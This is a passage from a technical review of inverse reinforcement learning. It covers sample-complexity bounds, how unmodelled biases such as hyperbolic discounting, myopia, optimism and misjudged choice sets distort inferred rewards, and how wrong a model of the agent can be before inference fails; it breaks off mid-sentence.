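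Their result requires every combination of weights to have some effect on behaviour. It also weakens if outcomes are partly random, because the randomness adds noise to the feature totals that the method tries to match. They expect that fitting the likelihood directly would remove this extra error, but that problem isn't convex. Nobody knows whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and fast to compute when outcomes are partly random.

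### What the finite-sample bounds count

A perfect planner makes no mistakes, so the frequency of its choices carries no information. If it always takes the same action in a given state, seeing that action once is as informative as seeing it many times. Most theorems about such agents therefore concern how much data the observer needs to learn the environment. Below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the allowed error and δ the allowed probability of failure.

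Komanduru and Honorio (2019) gave the earliest guarantee in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer knows the agent's policy, estimates the transition probabilities from samples, and looks for a reward under which the policy is optimal in the true environment. They assume that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to one, makes the agent's action better than every alternative by at least b. On the order of S² log(SA)/b² samples are then enough. This number grows without bound as b approaches zero, because even a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can then make the observed policy look suboptimal under every useful reward.

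Their full theorem also divides by α, the smallest probability of reaching any state in one step from the start. Since S states share a total probability of one, α can't exceed 1/S, so the requirement in that setting is really of order S³ log(SA). With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, b = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires more than 500 trillion samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, not an estimate of what a typical problem needs.

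In the other direction, Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some problems need at least the order of S log S samples. They construct a large family of environments that look much alike but each require a different reward, so an observer who cannot yet tell the environments apart cannot choose the reward. For S = 100 states, S log S is about 460, so the gap between the two results is enormous.

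Metelli and colleagues close the gap for a different goal, estimating the entire feasible reward set. Their observer can make queries, each of which names any state, action and time and returns a sampled next state and the agent's action there. The number of queries needed is of order

H³SA (S + log(1/δ))/ε²,

and they prove that sampling everywhere equally achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Their main theorem again takes the agent's policy as known. For 100 states, four actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and δ = 1/32, the lower bound comes to about 1.5 million queries in the hardest environment of that size. The extra factor of S arises because the estimate has to be accurate for every reward in the set at once.

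They also found that some common restrictions on the reward make the estimate unstable. Suppose the agent's chosen action leads to a park slightly more often than the alternative does, and otherwise to a car park. If rewards depend only on places, the park must be at least as good as the car park. An observer whose estimate of the transition is slightly wrong may believe that the chosen action leads to the park slightly less often than the alternative, and would conclude the opposite. The estimated set of rewards is then wrong by at least 1 on the scale from −1 to 1, however small the error in the transition. So restricting rewards to places can help identify a reward when the observer knows the transitions exactly, but it can cause large errors when the observer has to estimate them.

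Few observers can query any state they like. Lindner and colleagues study one that has to explore the environment from a fixed starting point and sees what the agent would do in the states it reaches. Their bound is of order H⁵SA/ε² samples, where ε limits the loss from acting on the inferred reward. This matches their bound for an observer who can make queries, so having to explore doesn't require more samples in the worst case. The bound lacks a factor of S that appears in the bound for the Hausdorff distance, but Metelli and colleagues point out that the older criterion is easier to satisfy, so the difference doesn't mean that Lindner and colleagues' method is better.

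All these numbers grow with S, which can itself grow very fast. Five variables with ten values each already make 100,000 states, an instance of what Rawat and Rust, following Bellman, call the "curse of dimensionality". In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) ask whether a compact description of the environment helps. They assume that rewards and transitions are both linear in a few known features. Estimating the feasible set still takes at least the order of S samples of the agent's behaviour, because its action in one state need not reveal its action in another. They therefore estimate something else: how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible under any proposed reward. The exploration this needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Without such features, the exploration needed is of the same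 order as in the formula from Metelli and colleagues, but counted in whole episodes.

An observer with a fixed collection of records can't explore. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) covers an observer who has some trajectories from the agent and others from someone who moves about more freely. The observer learns about the environment from the freer trajectories, and the number of these needed grows as 1/ε². The number needed from the agent does not depend on ε, because the observer only has to see, at least once, each state the agent ever visits. If the rarest corner on the woman's walks comes up on one walk in twenty, the chance of missing it in n walks is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent after 59 walks. If her walks are the only data, the observer also has to learn about the streets from them, and the number of walks needed again grows as 1/ε².

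| Work | What it counts | Order of the number | Does the observer know the agent's policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Trajectories by a Boltzmann-rational agent | d/ε² | No, but it knows the transitions |
| Komanduru and Honorio, 2019 | Sampled transitions | S² log(SA)/b² is enough | Yes |
| Komanduru and Honorio, 2021 | Trajectories | S log S is necessary | Yes |
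| Metelli and colleagues | Queries | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² is necessary and enough | Yes, in the main theorem |
| Lindner and colleagues | Steps of exploration | H⁵SA/ε² is enough | No |
| Lazzati and colleagues, large state spaces | Episodes of exploration | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² is necessary and enough without features | No |
| Lazzati and colleagues, fixed records | Trajectories by the agent and by others | Independent of ε for the agent, 1/ε² for the others | No |

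### Ambiguity that no repetition removes

If the data is fixed and nobody in it enters a certain alley, the observer never learns where the alley leads, and so cannot tell whether the woman was right to ignore it. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set is then impossible to learn, even from infinitely many trajectories. They recommend reporting two sets that the feasible set lies between. The smaller contains the rewards that fit her behaviour wherever the alley leads, and the larger contains those that fit for at least one possible destination.

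An unknown bias causes the same trouble even when the observer knows every street. Suppose the woman repeatedly chooses between a snack worth 3 now and a meal worth u that is d blocks away. She discounts hyperbolically, so the meal is worth u/(1 + kd) to her, and β = 1. The observer knows neither u nor k. Here are three explanations and the probability each gives to her choosing the meal:

| Value of the meal, u | Impatience, k | Meal one block away | Meal four blocks away |
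| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.188 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.378 |

At one block, all three explanations give the meal a value of 5 to her, as does every other pair with u = 5(1 + k). A million choices at that distance would let us estimate the 0.881 probability almost exactly, but would not change the prior odds between the three explanations. Small changes in u and k affect the log-likelihood in a fixed proportion, so the Fisher information matrix has no inverse and the standard errors of u and k are infinite.

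The difference matters to an assistant. If the meal is worth 10 but the assistant believes it is worth 20, it will turn down a treat worth 15 to save her appetite for the meal, and she loses 5.

Moving the meal to four blocks separates the explanations, though slowly. If u = 10 and k = 1 are the true values, the divergence from the explanation with u = 20 is

0.269 log(0.269/0.188) + 0.731 log(0.731/0.812) ≈ 0.0194

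per choice. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of 3.0, so the observer needs 3.0/0.0194, or about 150 choices, for the expected log odds to get there. Ruling out u = 7.5 to the same degree takes about 115. These are averages, and luck matters. After 150 choices, the evidence still favours u = 20 over the truth about 12 per cent of the time, and it takes some 300 choices to bring that down to 5 per cent.

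Suppose the observer doesn't have a short list and has to estimate u and k as continuous quantities. Seeing choices at two distances makes this possible, and with 150 choices at each distance, the standard errors are about 2.0 for u and 0.35 for k. An observer who already knew that k = 1 could use all 300 choices at one block and estimate u to within 0.36. Without knowing k, the observer would need about 33 times as many choices to match that precision.

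The observer also needs trajectories from more distances when it assumes less about the agent. If β is unknown too, it needs at least three distances. If the discount function could be anything, each new distance adds another unknown, so no number of distances d ≥ 1 is enough to determine u.

The contrast between repetition and variety also appears when several imperfect agents supply the data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues give a condition under which adding an agent is sure to narrow the set of possible rewards. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier agents visited, and let α be the share of its discounted time that the new agent spends outside them. If rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the set narrows whenever the new agent's stated maximum loss is below α/Z. With 100 pairs already visited and a fifth of the new agent's time spent elsewhere, the limit is 0.002. For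 comparison, the average reward in a town with 400 state-action pairs is 0.0025. An agent that only repeats the others' steps has α = 0 and can't meet the condition, although it may still narrow the set.

### Growing sure of the wrong answer

An observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for k. Suppose the true values are u = 10 and k = 1, but the observer assumes k = 0, meaning that distance makes no difference to the agent. Then u is the only unknown, and the standard error is finite again.

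If the meal is always one block away, the observer needs u − 3 = 2 to explain her choices and concludes that u = 5. If it is always four blocks away, the observer concludes that u = 2. If half of the choices are at each distance, the observer's model has to assign the same probability at both distances. The best fit is the average of 0.881 and 0.269, which is 0.575 and corresponds to u ≈ 3.30.

More data make the observer more confident in the estimate of 3.30. The observer would report a standard error of about 2.0/√n after n choices, which is 0.20 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. At 10,000 choices, the estimate is more than 300 standard errors below the true value of 10. For a Bayesian observer, each additional choice multiplies the odds of 3.30 over 10 by about ten on average, because under the observer's model an agent who valued the meal at 10 would almost never choose the snack.

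The value 3.30 gives the predictions closest to her behaviour in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Likelihood methods generally converge to the closest fit in this sense when the model is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They show that the divergence between the agent's trajectories and those of the inferred agent is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the divergence that remains under the best reward the model allows. The second falls as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, and is the only term that shrinks with more trajectories. The theorem therefore guarantees a fast approach to the best available imitation of the agent, but the reward that produces this imitation may be quite unlike the agent's own.

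The remaining divergence in the example is about 0.21 per choice. If the observer had also considered the true explanation, the log odds in its favour would rise by that amount with each choice, and the odds against k = 0 would reach 20 to 1 after 14 or 15 choices. Even without an alternative in mind, the observer could notice that she chooses the meal 88 per cent of the time at one block and 27 per cent at four, while the model predicts 57 per cent at both. If all the choices had been at one block, the wrong model would have fitted perfectly. Varied situations can therefore also expose a wrong assumption, but only if the observer checks the fit in each situation separately.

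Adding agents doesn't solve the problem either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct data from several imperfect agents for which their method gets arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. On the same data, the errors of a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the agents both stay above a fixed size.

### How much data experiments have used

Experiments have used anywhere from three trajectories to more than a hundred million, largely because they differ in how much is unknown. The three walks in Evans and colleagues' example gave a probability of only 0.59 for the café. If their model began with even odds, each walk added an average of about 0.12 to the log odds. At that rate, about 25 walks would bring the odds to 20 to 1.

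Banerjee and colleagues had only three attention weights to estimate and used 125 trips per driver. Shah and colleagues' network learned a whole planner from 7,000 policies, which contain roughly a million choices. A person making 50 recorded choices a day would take about 55 years to make that many.

The Google Maps system uses even more data, 110 million trips, but its designers wanted good routes and did not need to separate drivers' preferences from their biases. A few hundred well-chosen trips might be more useful for studying those biases than 110 million ordinary ones.

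### Choosing the next situation

The choice between the snack and a meal four blocks away broke the tie, but it was a poor experiment because all three explanations still predicted fairly similar behaviour. The observer could instead offer the woman a choice between the meal and something worth 15, both available immediately. If u = 10, she takes the meal less than 1 per cent of the time, and if u = 20, more than 99 per cent. A single choice then gives odds of about 150 to 1 between two explanations, whereas it took 150 of the earlier choices to reach 20 to 1. Since neither option involves a delay, her impatience doesn't affect the result, whatever her discount function.

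In general, the observer can find such questions by picking the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. For each possible situation, the observer calculates how likely each answer is under the current beliefs, how it would change those beliefs, and how much uncertainty would remain on average. When the three explanations are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Another choice with the meal one block away removes none of it. The choice at four blocks removes 0.02 bits on average, and the offer of 15 removes 0.88.

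The gain is also large when u and k are continuous. Once a few such offers have shown that u is near 10, the observer can use 150 choices to compare the meal with something worth 10, both available immediately, and another 150 to repeat the original choice at one block. With the same total of 300 choices, the standard error of u falls from 2.0 to about 0.16, and that of k from 0.35 to about 0.11. This requires offering things whose value to the agent is already known on the same scale as u, which is easier with money than with lunch.

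A question often separates explanations well when each one firmly predicts the agent's choice but they disagree, leaving the observer uncertain what the agent will do. The observer's uncertainty alone is not enough, because a careless agent's choices are always unpredictable and watching more of them can still be nearly useless.

Lindner and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when exploring an unknown environment, where a plausible rule for choosing situations did worse than choosing at random. The simple version of their algorithm, AceIRL, goes wherever the current estimates are most uncertain. The full version plans each round of exploration to leave as little uncertainty as possible afterwards, and it ignores uncertainty about policies that are already clearly bad. In one of their test environments, four paths with unknown transition probabilities lead away from the start and one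 of them ends in a reward. The average number of samples needed to bring the normalised loss below 0.4 was 10,780 for the full version, 17,840 for random exploration and 24,180 for the simple version.

The advantage also depends on how often the observer updates its plan. The full version needed 10,780 samples when it updated after every 50 episodes and 16,160 when it updated after every 200, which is not much better than random exploration. An observer who could query any state directly needed only 1,900. In three smaller environments from earlier work, the full version did about as well as random exploration in two and slightly better in the third, presumably because steering the exploration could help little there.

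An observer of people usually has less control than this. The observer can't move a café four blocks for an experiment, and people who notice they are being tested may start to choose differently. But an observer can often select from existing records. If a thousand walks are available and the budget allows for studying fifty, choosing walks on which a shop was closed, a route was blocked or the starting point was unusual will generally narrow down the reward and the bias far more than choosing fifty ordinary walks.

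## What a bias does to the inference when it is modelled and when it is ignored

Ignoring the woman's impatience left the observer confident in a wrong value for her meal. This doesn't mean that an impatient agent is harder to learn from than a patient one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a bias obscures the agent's reward when the observer knows about the bias, and how much error it causes when the observer doesn't. They simulated all their agents because no experimenter can choose a person's biases, and nobody knows a person's true reward well enough to check the observer's answer.

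### Eight changes to one equation

A perfect planner can find the value of each state by starting from a guess and repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], summing over the next states s′.

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this update.

| Part changed | Bias | What replaces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
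| Maximum | Random error | An average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value) |
| Transitions | Illusion of control | T to the power n, rescaled to sum to one |
| Transitions | Optimism or pessimism | T × exp(ω[r + γV]), rescaled to sum to one |
| Reward | Prospect bias | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 + \|r\|) for losses |
| Sum | Attention to extremes | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
| Discounting | Myopic discounting | A smaller γ |
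| Discounting | Myopic planning | Only h rounds of the update |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

The version with random error is the soft Bellman equation without the entropy bonus.

The hyperbolic version is less like the woman's impatience than its name suggests. If outcomes are certain, n rounds of the update turn a single reward R into a value of R/(1 + nkR), so

1/value = 1/R + nk.

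Moving two rewards further away by the same number of steps adds the same amount to both totals, so the agent's ranking of them never changes. The agent is impatient, but it would never set out for the café and then give in to doughnuts.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two random states. Each of three states carried a reward with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the agent's planner exactly, including the strength of its bias, and applied Bayes' rule without approximation to trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored the observer by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer that gives all 64 reward functions the same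 probability has a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.16.

Every bias except the prospect bias had at least one strength at which the agent revealed more about its reward than a perfect planner did. The advantage was largest with 30 steps, where the most informative agent was an optimist with ω = 3.16, which treats an even chance of an outcome one point better as a 96 per cent chance. The second was an "illusion of control" agent with n = 0.1, which, despite the label, underrates its control and treats a 90 per cent chance as 55 per cent. The third was a Boltzmann agent with β = 10.

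This comparison uses each bias at its best setting for inference. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that a typical biased person's reward is easy to infer. The prospect bias probably didn't help because an agent with that bias still plans perfectly, but for a compressed version of its reward.

The reason a bias can help is that it may make the agent's behaviour depend on parts of the reward that a perfect planner can ignore. Chan and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between the reward θ and the policy π:

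I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π).

H(θ) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, and H(θ|π) is the average uncertainty left once the observer knows the whole policy. No inference method can lower the expected log loss by more than the difference between them, I(θ; π).

Suppose the observer knows that the café is worth 10 to the woman, or 8.1 from the door of the doughnut shop, and thinks doughnuts are equally likely to be worth 6 or 0 to her. If she plans perfectly, she walks past the shop in both cases. The observer's one bit of uncertainty then remains after any number of visits, and the mutual information between her behaviour and the value of doughnuts is zero. If she instead looks only one step ahead and walks on unless something there attracts her, she stops when doughnuts are worth 6 and walks on when they are worth 0, so the observer learns their value from one visit.

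The same short-sightedness can also hide information. An observer might know that doughnuts are worth 6 but not whether the café is worth 5 or 10. A perfect planner would stop for doughnuts if the café is worth 5 and walk on if it is worth 10, but the short-sighted woman stops either way, so the observer can't tell the two values apart from her choice. A bias therefore helps or hinders the inference depending on which rewards the observer is trying to distinguish.

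Chan and colleagues found examples like this on a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, with holes worth -10 and two prizes worth up to 4 each. A perfect planner took the long way round a hole to a prize worth 4, whether the other prize was worth 1 or nothing. An agent that planned five steps ahead went for the smaller prize when it was worth 1. An optimist risked the hole to reach whichever prize was larger, while the perfect planner moved away from the hole in either case.

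Random errors are also informative about the reward, because how often the agent makes them depends on how much better one action is than another. Chan and colleagues prove that an agent that errs this way can be arbitrarily more informative than one that always chooses perfectly, but they assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy.

With limited data, an agent's choices reveal the most about its reward when it makes a moderate amount of error. For the woman at the door, each visit gives the most Fisher information about the 2.1-point difference when β is about 1.1. The information is 40 times smaller at β = 0.1, where her choices are nearly random, and about 145 times smaller at β = 5, where she almost never stops.

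### Short-sighted drivers

A simulated driving task gave the same result in a more realistic setting. A driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer considers four possible weights on speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. The observer knows this planning horizon. Chan and colleagues also tried a maximum-likelihood method. They scored the inferred reward by its cosine similarity to the true one (1 is a perfect match) and by how well a car optimising it would drive (1 is optimal, and 0 is driving straight on at constant speed).

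| Planning horizon | Information gained | Similarity of inferred reward | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With the longest horizon, the driver merged between the two cars whatever its weight on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about that weight. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if their weight on speed was high enough. The information gains closely match this account, which predicts a gain of log 2 ≈ 0.693 if two of the four weights lead to overtaking and 0.562 if only one does.

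The last column varies much less than the similarity, because a fairly inaccurate reward can still produce decent driving. The maximum-likelihood method started its search from the true weights, which a real observer would not know. The similarities are therefore better evidence of how much information the driving contains than of how well the method would work in practice.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This helps only if the observer knows the bias. It would also need testing, because a person pretending to be short-sighted may not behave like the observer's model of it.

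### Treating a biased agent as merely noisy

When the observer instead assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10, the inference worsened by much more than any difference between the biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the trajectories and keep the prior.

Inference can be worse than no inference because the observer may become confident in a false reward. Suppose the woman discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and makes no random errors. The café is worth 10, and the observer starts with even odds on whether doughnuts are worth 6, the true value, or 10. At the door the café is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3 to her, so she stops in both cases, and an observer who knows her bias stays at even odds. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 gives a stop a probability of 0.11 if doughnuts are worth 6 and 0.87 if they are worth 10. One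 stop moves this observer's odds to 8 to 1 in favour of the wrong value, and three stops move them to about 500 to 1. The log loss rises from 0.69 before any stops to 2.2 after one and 6.2 after three.

A rough model of the bias is often good enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing myopic discounting with myopic planning did less harm than ignoring myopia.

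The interrupted walk to the café shows why. With doughnuts worth 10, an observer who assumes k = 1 puts the café's value between 14 and 30. With k = 0.5 the range is about 13 to 20, and with k = 2 it is about 14 to 50. The upper limit changes a lot, but all three observers conclude that she prefers the café. An observer who treats her as patient but noisy has to explain either setting out or stopping as a mistake.

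Shah and colleagues found only a modest gain from learning the agent's biases. Chan and colleagues point out that the earlier work used an imperfect learned planner, whereas they used an exact one, which shows how large the gain can be.

### Fitting the rationality parameter

An observer who has no model of the bias can at least adjust β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compares a default of β = 1 with a value estimated for each agent. The agents moved over a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the reward assigned a number to each of four colours. To estimate β, the researchers gave the agent four known rewards, collected five demonstrations for each, and chose the β that made those demonstrations most probable. The observer then saw five demonstrations for an unknown reward.

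For Boltzmann-rational agents, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. The default β did badly when the agent was noisier than the observer assumed, but about as well as the fitted and true values when the agent was more reliable.

A wrong β would do no harm if the observer could make up for it by rescaling the reward. Ghosal and colleagues rule this out by considering only rewards of the same overall size. If the agent then makes a choice that loses an amount L, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

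exp(−βL),

where β is the value the observer assumes. The higher it is, the more strongly each mistake counts against the truth.

Suppose walking on is worth 2.1 more to the woman than stopping, and her true β is 0.5. The probability that she stops at least twice in three visits is then about one in six. An observer compares the true reward with its mirror image, in which stopping is better by 2.1. After two stops and one walk, the odds in favour of the mirror image are 2.9 to 1 if the observer assumes the correct β, 1.1 to 1 if it assumes 0.05, and about 36,000 to 1 if it assumes 5. The observer favours the wrong meal in all three cases, but if it assumes 5, other evidence, such as her saying that she prefers the café, would hardly change its conclusion.

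Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues support the advice to guess β low. Underestimating β increased the numerical error in the inferred reward but had little effect on how well a plan based on it performed. Their argument that underestimating β is harmless when the agent is perfect is weaker support. It relies on the true reward remaining a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes, which isn't true in general. At a finite β, a reward that puts the chosen option further ahead of the others makes the choice more probable than the true reward does.

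*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in simulated grids, with agents ranging from random to optimal. With one demonstration, the observer predicted best when it assumed a β below the true one. With 7 and then 15 demonstrations, the effect of a mismatch became clearer, though a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate. A low β limits how much a few lucky or unlucky choices can change the observer's inference, and this limit matters less with more data.

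Assuming the true value doesn't always minimise the observer's expected loss. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) found this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* for a related parameter, which describes how well a person chooses between different ways of giving feedback.

### How far noise can stand in for bias

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated agents biases from Chan and colleagues' list, together with random errors at β = 1. Fitting β helped with myopia and with attention to extremes. For an agent with both biases, the normalised loss (0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as random) was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the exact model of the biases. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap, so we can't conclude from this test that the exact model was better. In many of the tests with a single bias, however, there was still a large gap between the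 fitted β and the exact model.

Myopia probably resembles noise because distant rewards hardly affect a myopic agent, so its actions look more equal in value and its choices become more random. A lower β captures some of this. Optimism consistently leads the agent towards risky squares, and fitting β did not help with this bias. The β that best described an optimist also varied from one reward to another, so a β learned on the known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one.

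With γ = 0.1, a Boltzmann model could reproduce the myopic agent's behaviour almost exactly, but it could do so about equally well with every candidate reward, so the observer could not pick out the true one. The observer also could not identify the true reward under extreme optimism, because all the candidates fitted about equally badly.

These results seem more encouraging than Chan and colleagues' finding that a Boltzmann model can be worse than the prior. The difference probably comes partly from the value of β and partly from the score. Chan and colleagues kept β at 10, while a fitted β can fall to allow for an agent's apparent mistakes. They also used the log loss, which grows without limit as the observer becomes sure of a false reward. Ghosal and colleagues scored the observer's plan, and a false reward may still lead to a good plan. For myopic agents, the model with the default β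 did worse when they raised that default from 1 to 5, as we would expect from this explanation, and came closer to the fitted model when they lowered it to 0.5. A fitted β is therefore a reasonable safeguard against overconfidence for an assistant, but the observer can't use it to identify which choices the bias has distorted.

### Options the agent never had

An observer who knows exactly how an agent chooses can still infer the wrong reward by misjudging which options the agent considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and never notices a cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared both bags will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Observing more shopping trips won't correct this error if the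 shopper overlooks the cheaper bag every time.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They gave the agent one list of possible routes and the observer another. The agent always chose the best route on its own list, and the observer treated the agent as Boltzmann-rational. The table shows the average reward the observer lost by assuming the wrong list instead of knowing the right one. A negative number means the mistake helped. "Best route" means the best on either list.

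| Observer's list | Could the agent take the best route? | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some routes missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some routes missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so these errors usually didn't change the observer's plan. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the agent's list with the observer's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero whenever both orders are equally likely and the agent would choose the same route from either list.

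The last row is much worse because the agent's choice can be the worst route on the observer's list. In one example, the agent had only two routes, both long and through lava, and took the slightly better one. All the alternatives on the observer's list were shorter and had less lava, so the observer concluded that the agent liked lava and long walks. One of the row's 24 cases lost 24.7, which accounts for half of the row's average.

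Small errors in modelling a bias can matter too. In a separate test, the agent considered only routes that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal". The observer's list of routes also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this extra route led to a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a long list of options, since that makes the last kind of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a short one. They consider someone who uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee and can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the observer assumes that the person could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that the person wanted to spill. If it assumes that the person could only have done something similar or clumsier, the same demonstration suggests that the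 person wanted to keep the cup upright. They prove that when a person always chooses the best available option, a list that is too long can make the observer certain of the wrong reward. With a list that is too short, the observer at worst learns nothing.

The table gives some support to both recommendations. A long list did no harm when the agent could take the best route, but it did harm when the agent couldn't, as with the person using the joystick. A short list did almost no harm, but only when the agent could do everything on it. An observer who shortens the list by guesswork may drop real options and keep impossible ones, which is the worst case. Jonnavittula and Losey reduce this risk by starting from what the person did and adding noisy or simpler versions of it.

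They also show why the observer can't wait for the person to reveal the other options. Suppose the person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and strongly prefers tilting, with β = 5 and a reward difference of 1. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the observer has seen the cup turned over even once is at most 29 per cent.

The two papers' results also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too long a list makes the observer overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make the observer underconfident. The proof assumes a perfect agent, so each added option can only rule out rewards. If the observer allows for errors by the agent, an added option may instead leave it less sure. This may happen when the added option is nearly as good as the chosen one under the reward it thinks most likely, because the choice then becomes less probable under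 that reward.

### Tests with people

Ghosal and colleagues assigned the rewards themselves, so people's rewards were known. Seven people steered an agent over the coloured grid to collect points, and also judged which of two recorded routes was better. The researchers deliberately made the steering hard: the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. They estimated each person's β from four of the five assigned rewards and tested it on the fifth.

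Fitting β improved inference from the steering (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the observer used the fitted values to decide which kind of question to ask (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values are too small if the tests treated the trials as independent. Many of the errors were probably slips caused by the controls, and a Boltzmann model fits such slips better than it fits impatience or optimism.

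Beliaev and Pedarsani's method doesn't need assigned rewards, because it compares several people who share the same reward. It adjusts that reward to reduce the mismatch between the model and each person's behaviour, and gives more weight to people with a higher β. It lowers a person's β when the model of that person collects more of the inferred reward than the person did. They tested the method on both simulated and human demonstrations, but they couldn't check the biases it inferred from the human ones, because the true biases weren't known.

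*Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β, which appears only multiplied by that feature's weight in the reward. One set of demonstrations therefore can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about a vase from one who wasn't thinking about it. If the weight stays the same, a second set, given after the robot has asked about the vase, can show that the person's attention changed.

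*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives the clearest recent example of a single β failing, although its biased judgments were simulated. The researchers took questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained on these preferences answered correctly about 1.7 per cent of the time, whichever fixed β the researchers used, compared with 42.4 per cent before this training. A fixed β can't help because it changes the weight of all the comparisons equally, so the model still learns to prefer the biased answer, which most of the comparisons favour.

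The researchers then used another language model to estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for those that probably did. Since biased preferences outnumber the others three to one, the inference favours the correct answer once their β is less than a third of the β for the rest. With this change, the trained model was right 67.6 per cent of the time. Compared with training at a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the detector recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, and by at most one point for the four types on which it performed close to chance.

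## How wrong the model of the agent may be

Every planner described so far is a simplification, so an observer of real people will always assume one that is somewhat wrong. Better models of people will steadily lead to better inferences if a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the inferred reward, but if it can cause a large error, even a very good model may not be good enough. Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

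### A small error with a large effect

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure error in the planner by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities and those the observer's model gives for the same reward. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, such as feature weights.

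Their first, discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any set of recorded actions, they can construct an agent that is as close to the planner as we like, in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

To construct this agent, they start from the observer's model and pick a true reward far from the one the observer will infer. Under that reward, the agent has an unusually strong preference for actions in a tiny interval around each recorded action. The intervals are so narrow that this preference hardly affects the divergence, but it makes the recorded actions the agent's most likely ones.

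In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means the agent prefers low numbers, and θ near 1 means it prefers high ones. The agent's θ is almost 0, but it is a billion times more drawn to numbers in a tiny interval around 1 than the model allows. The observer sees only one choice, which is 1, and infers that θ is about 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the agent picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices.

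The construction is adversarial because Hong and colleagues design the agent after seeing the data, giving it a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. New choices by the same agent would probably fall outside the intervals, and with enough of them the observer would infer the right θ. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible dataset, but it gives little reason to expect such errors when the agent is an ordinary person.

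### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The second result by Hong and colleagues is more hopeful. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. Under a condition explained below,

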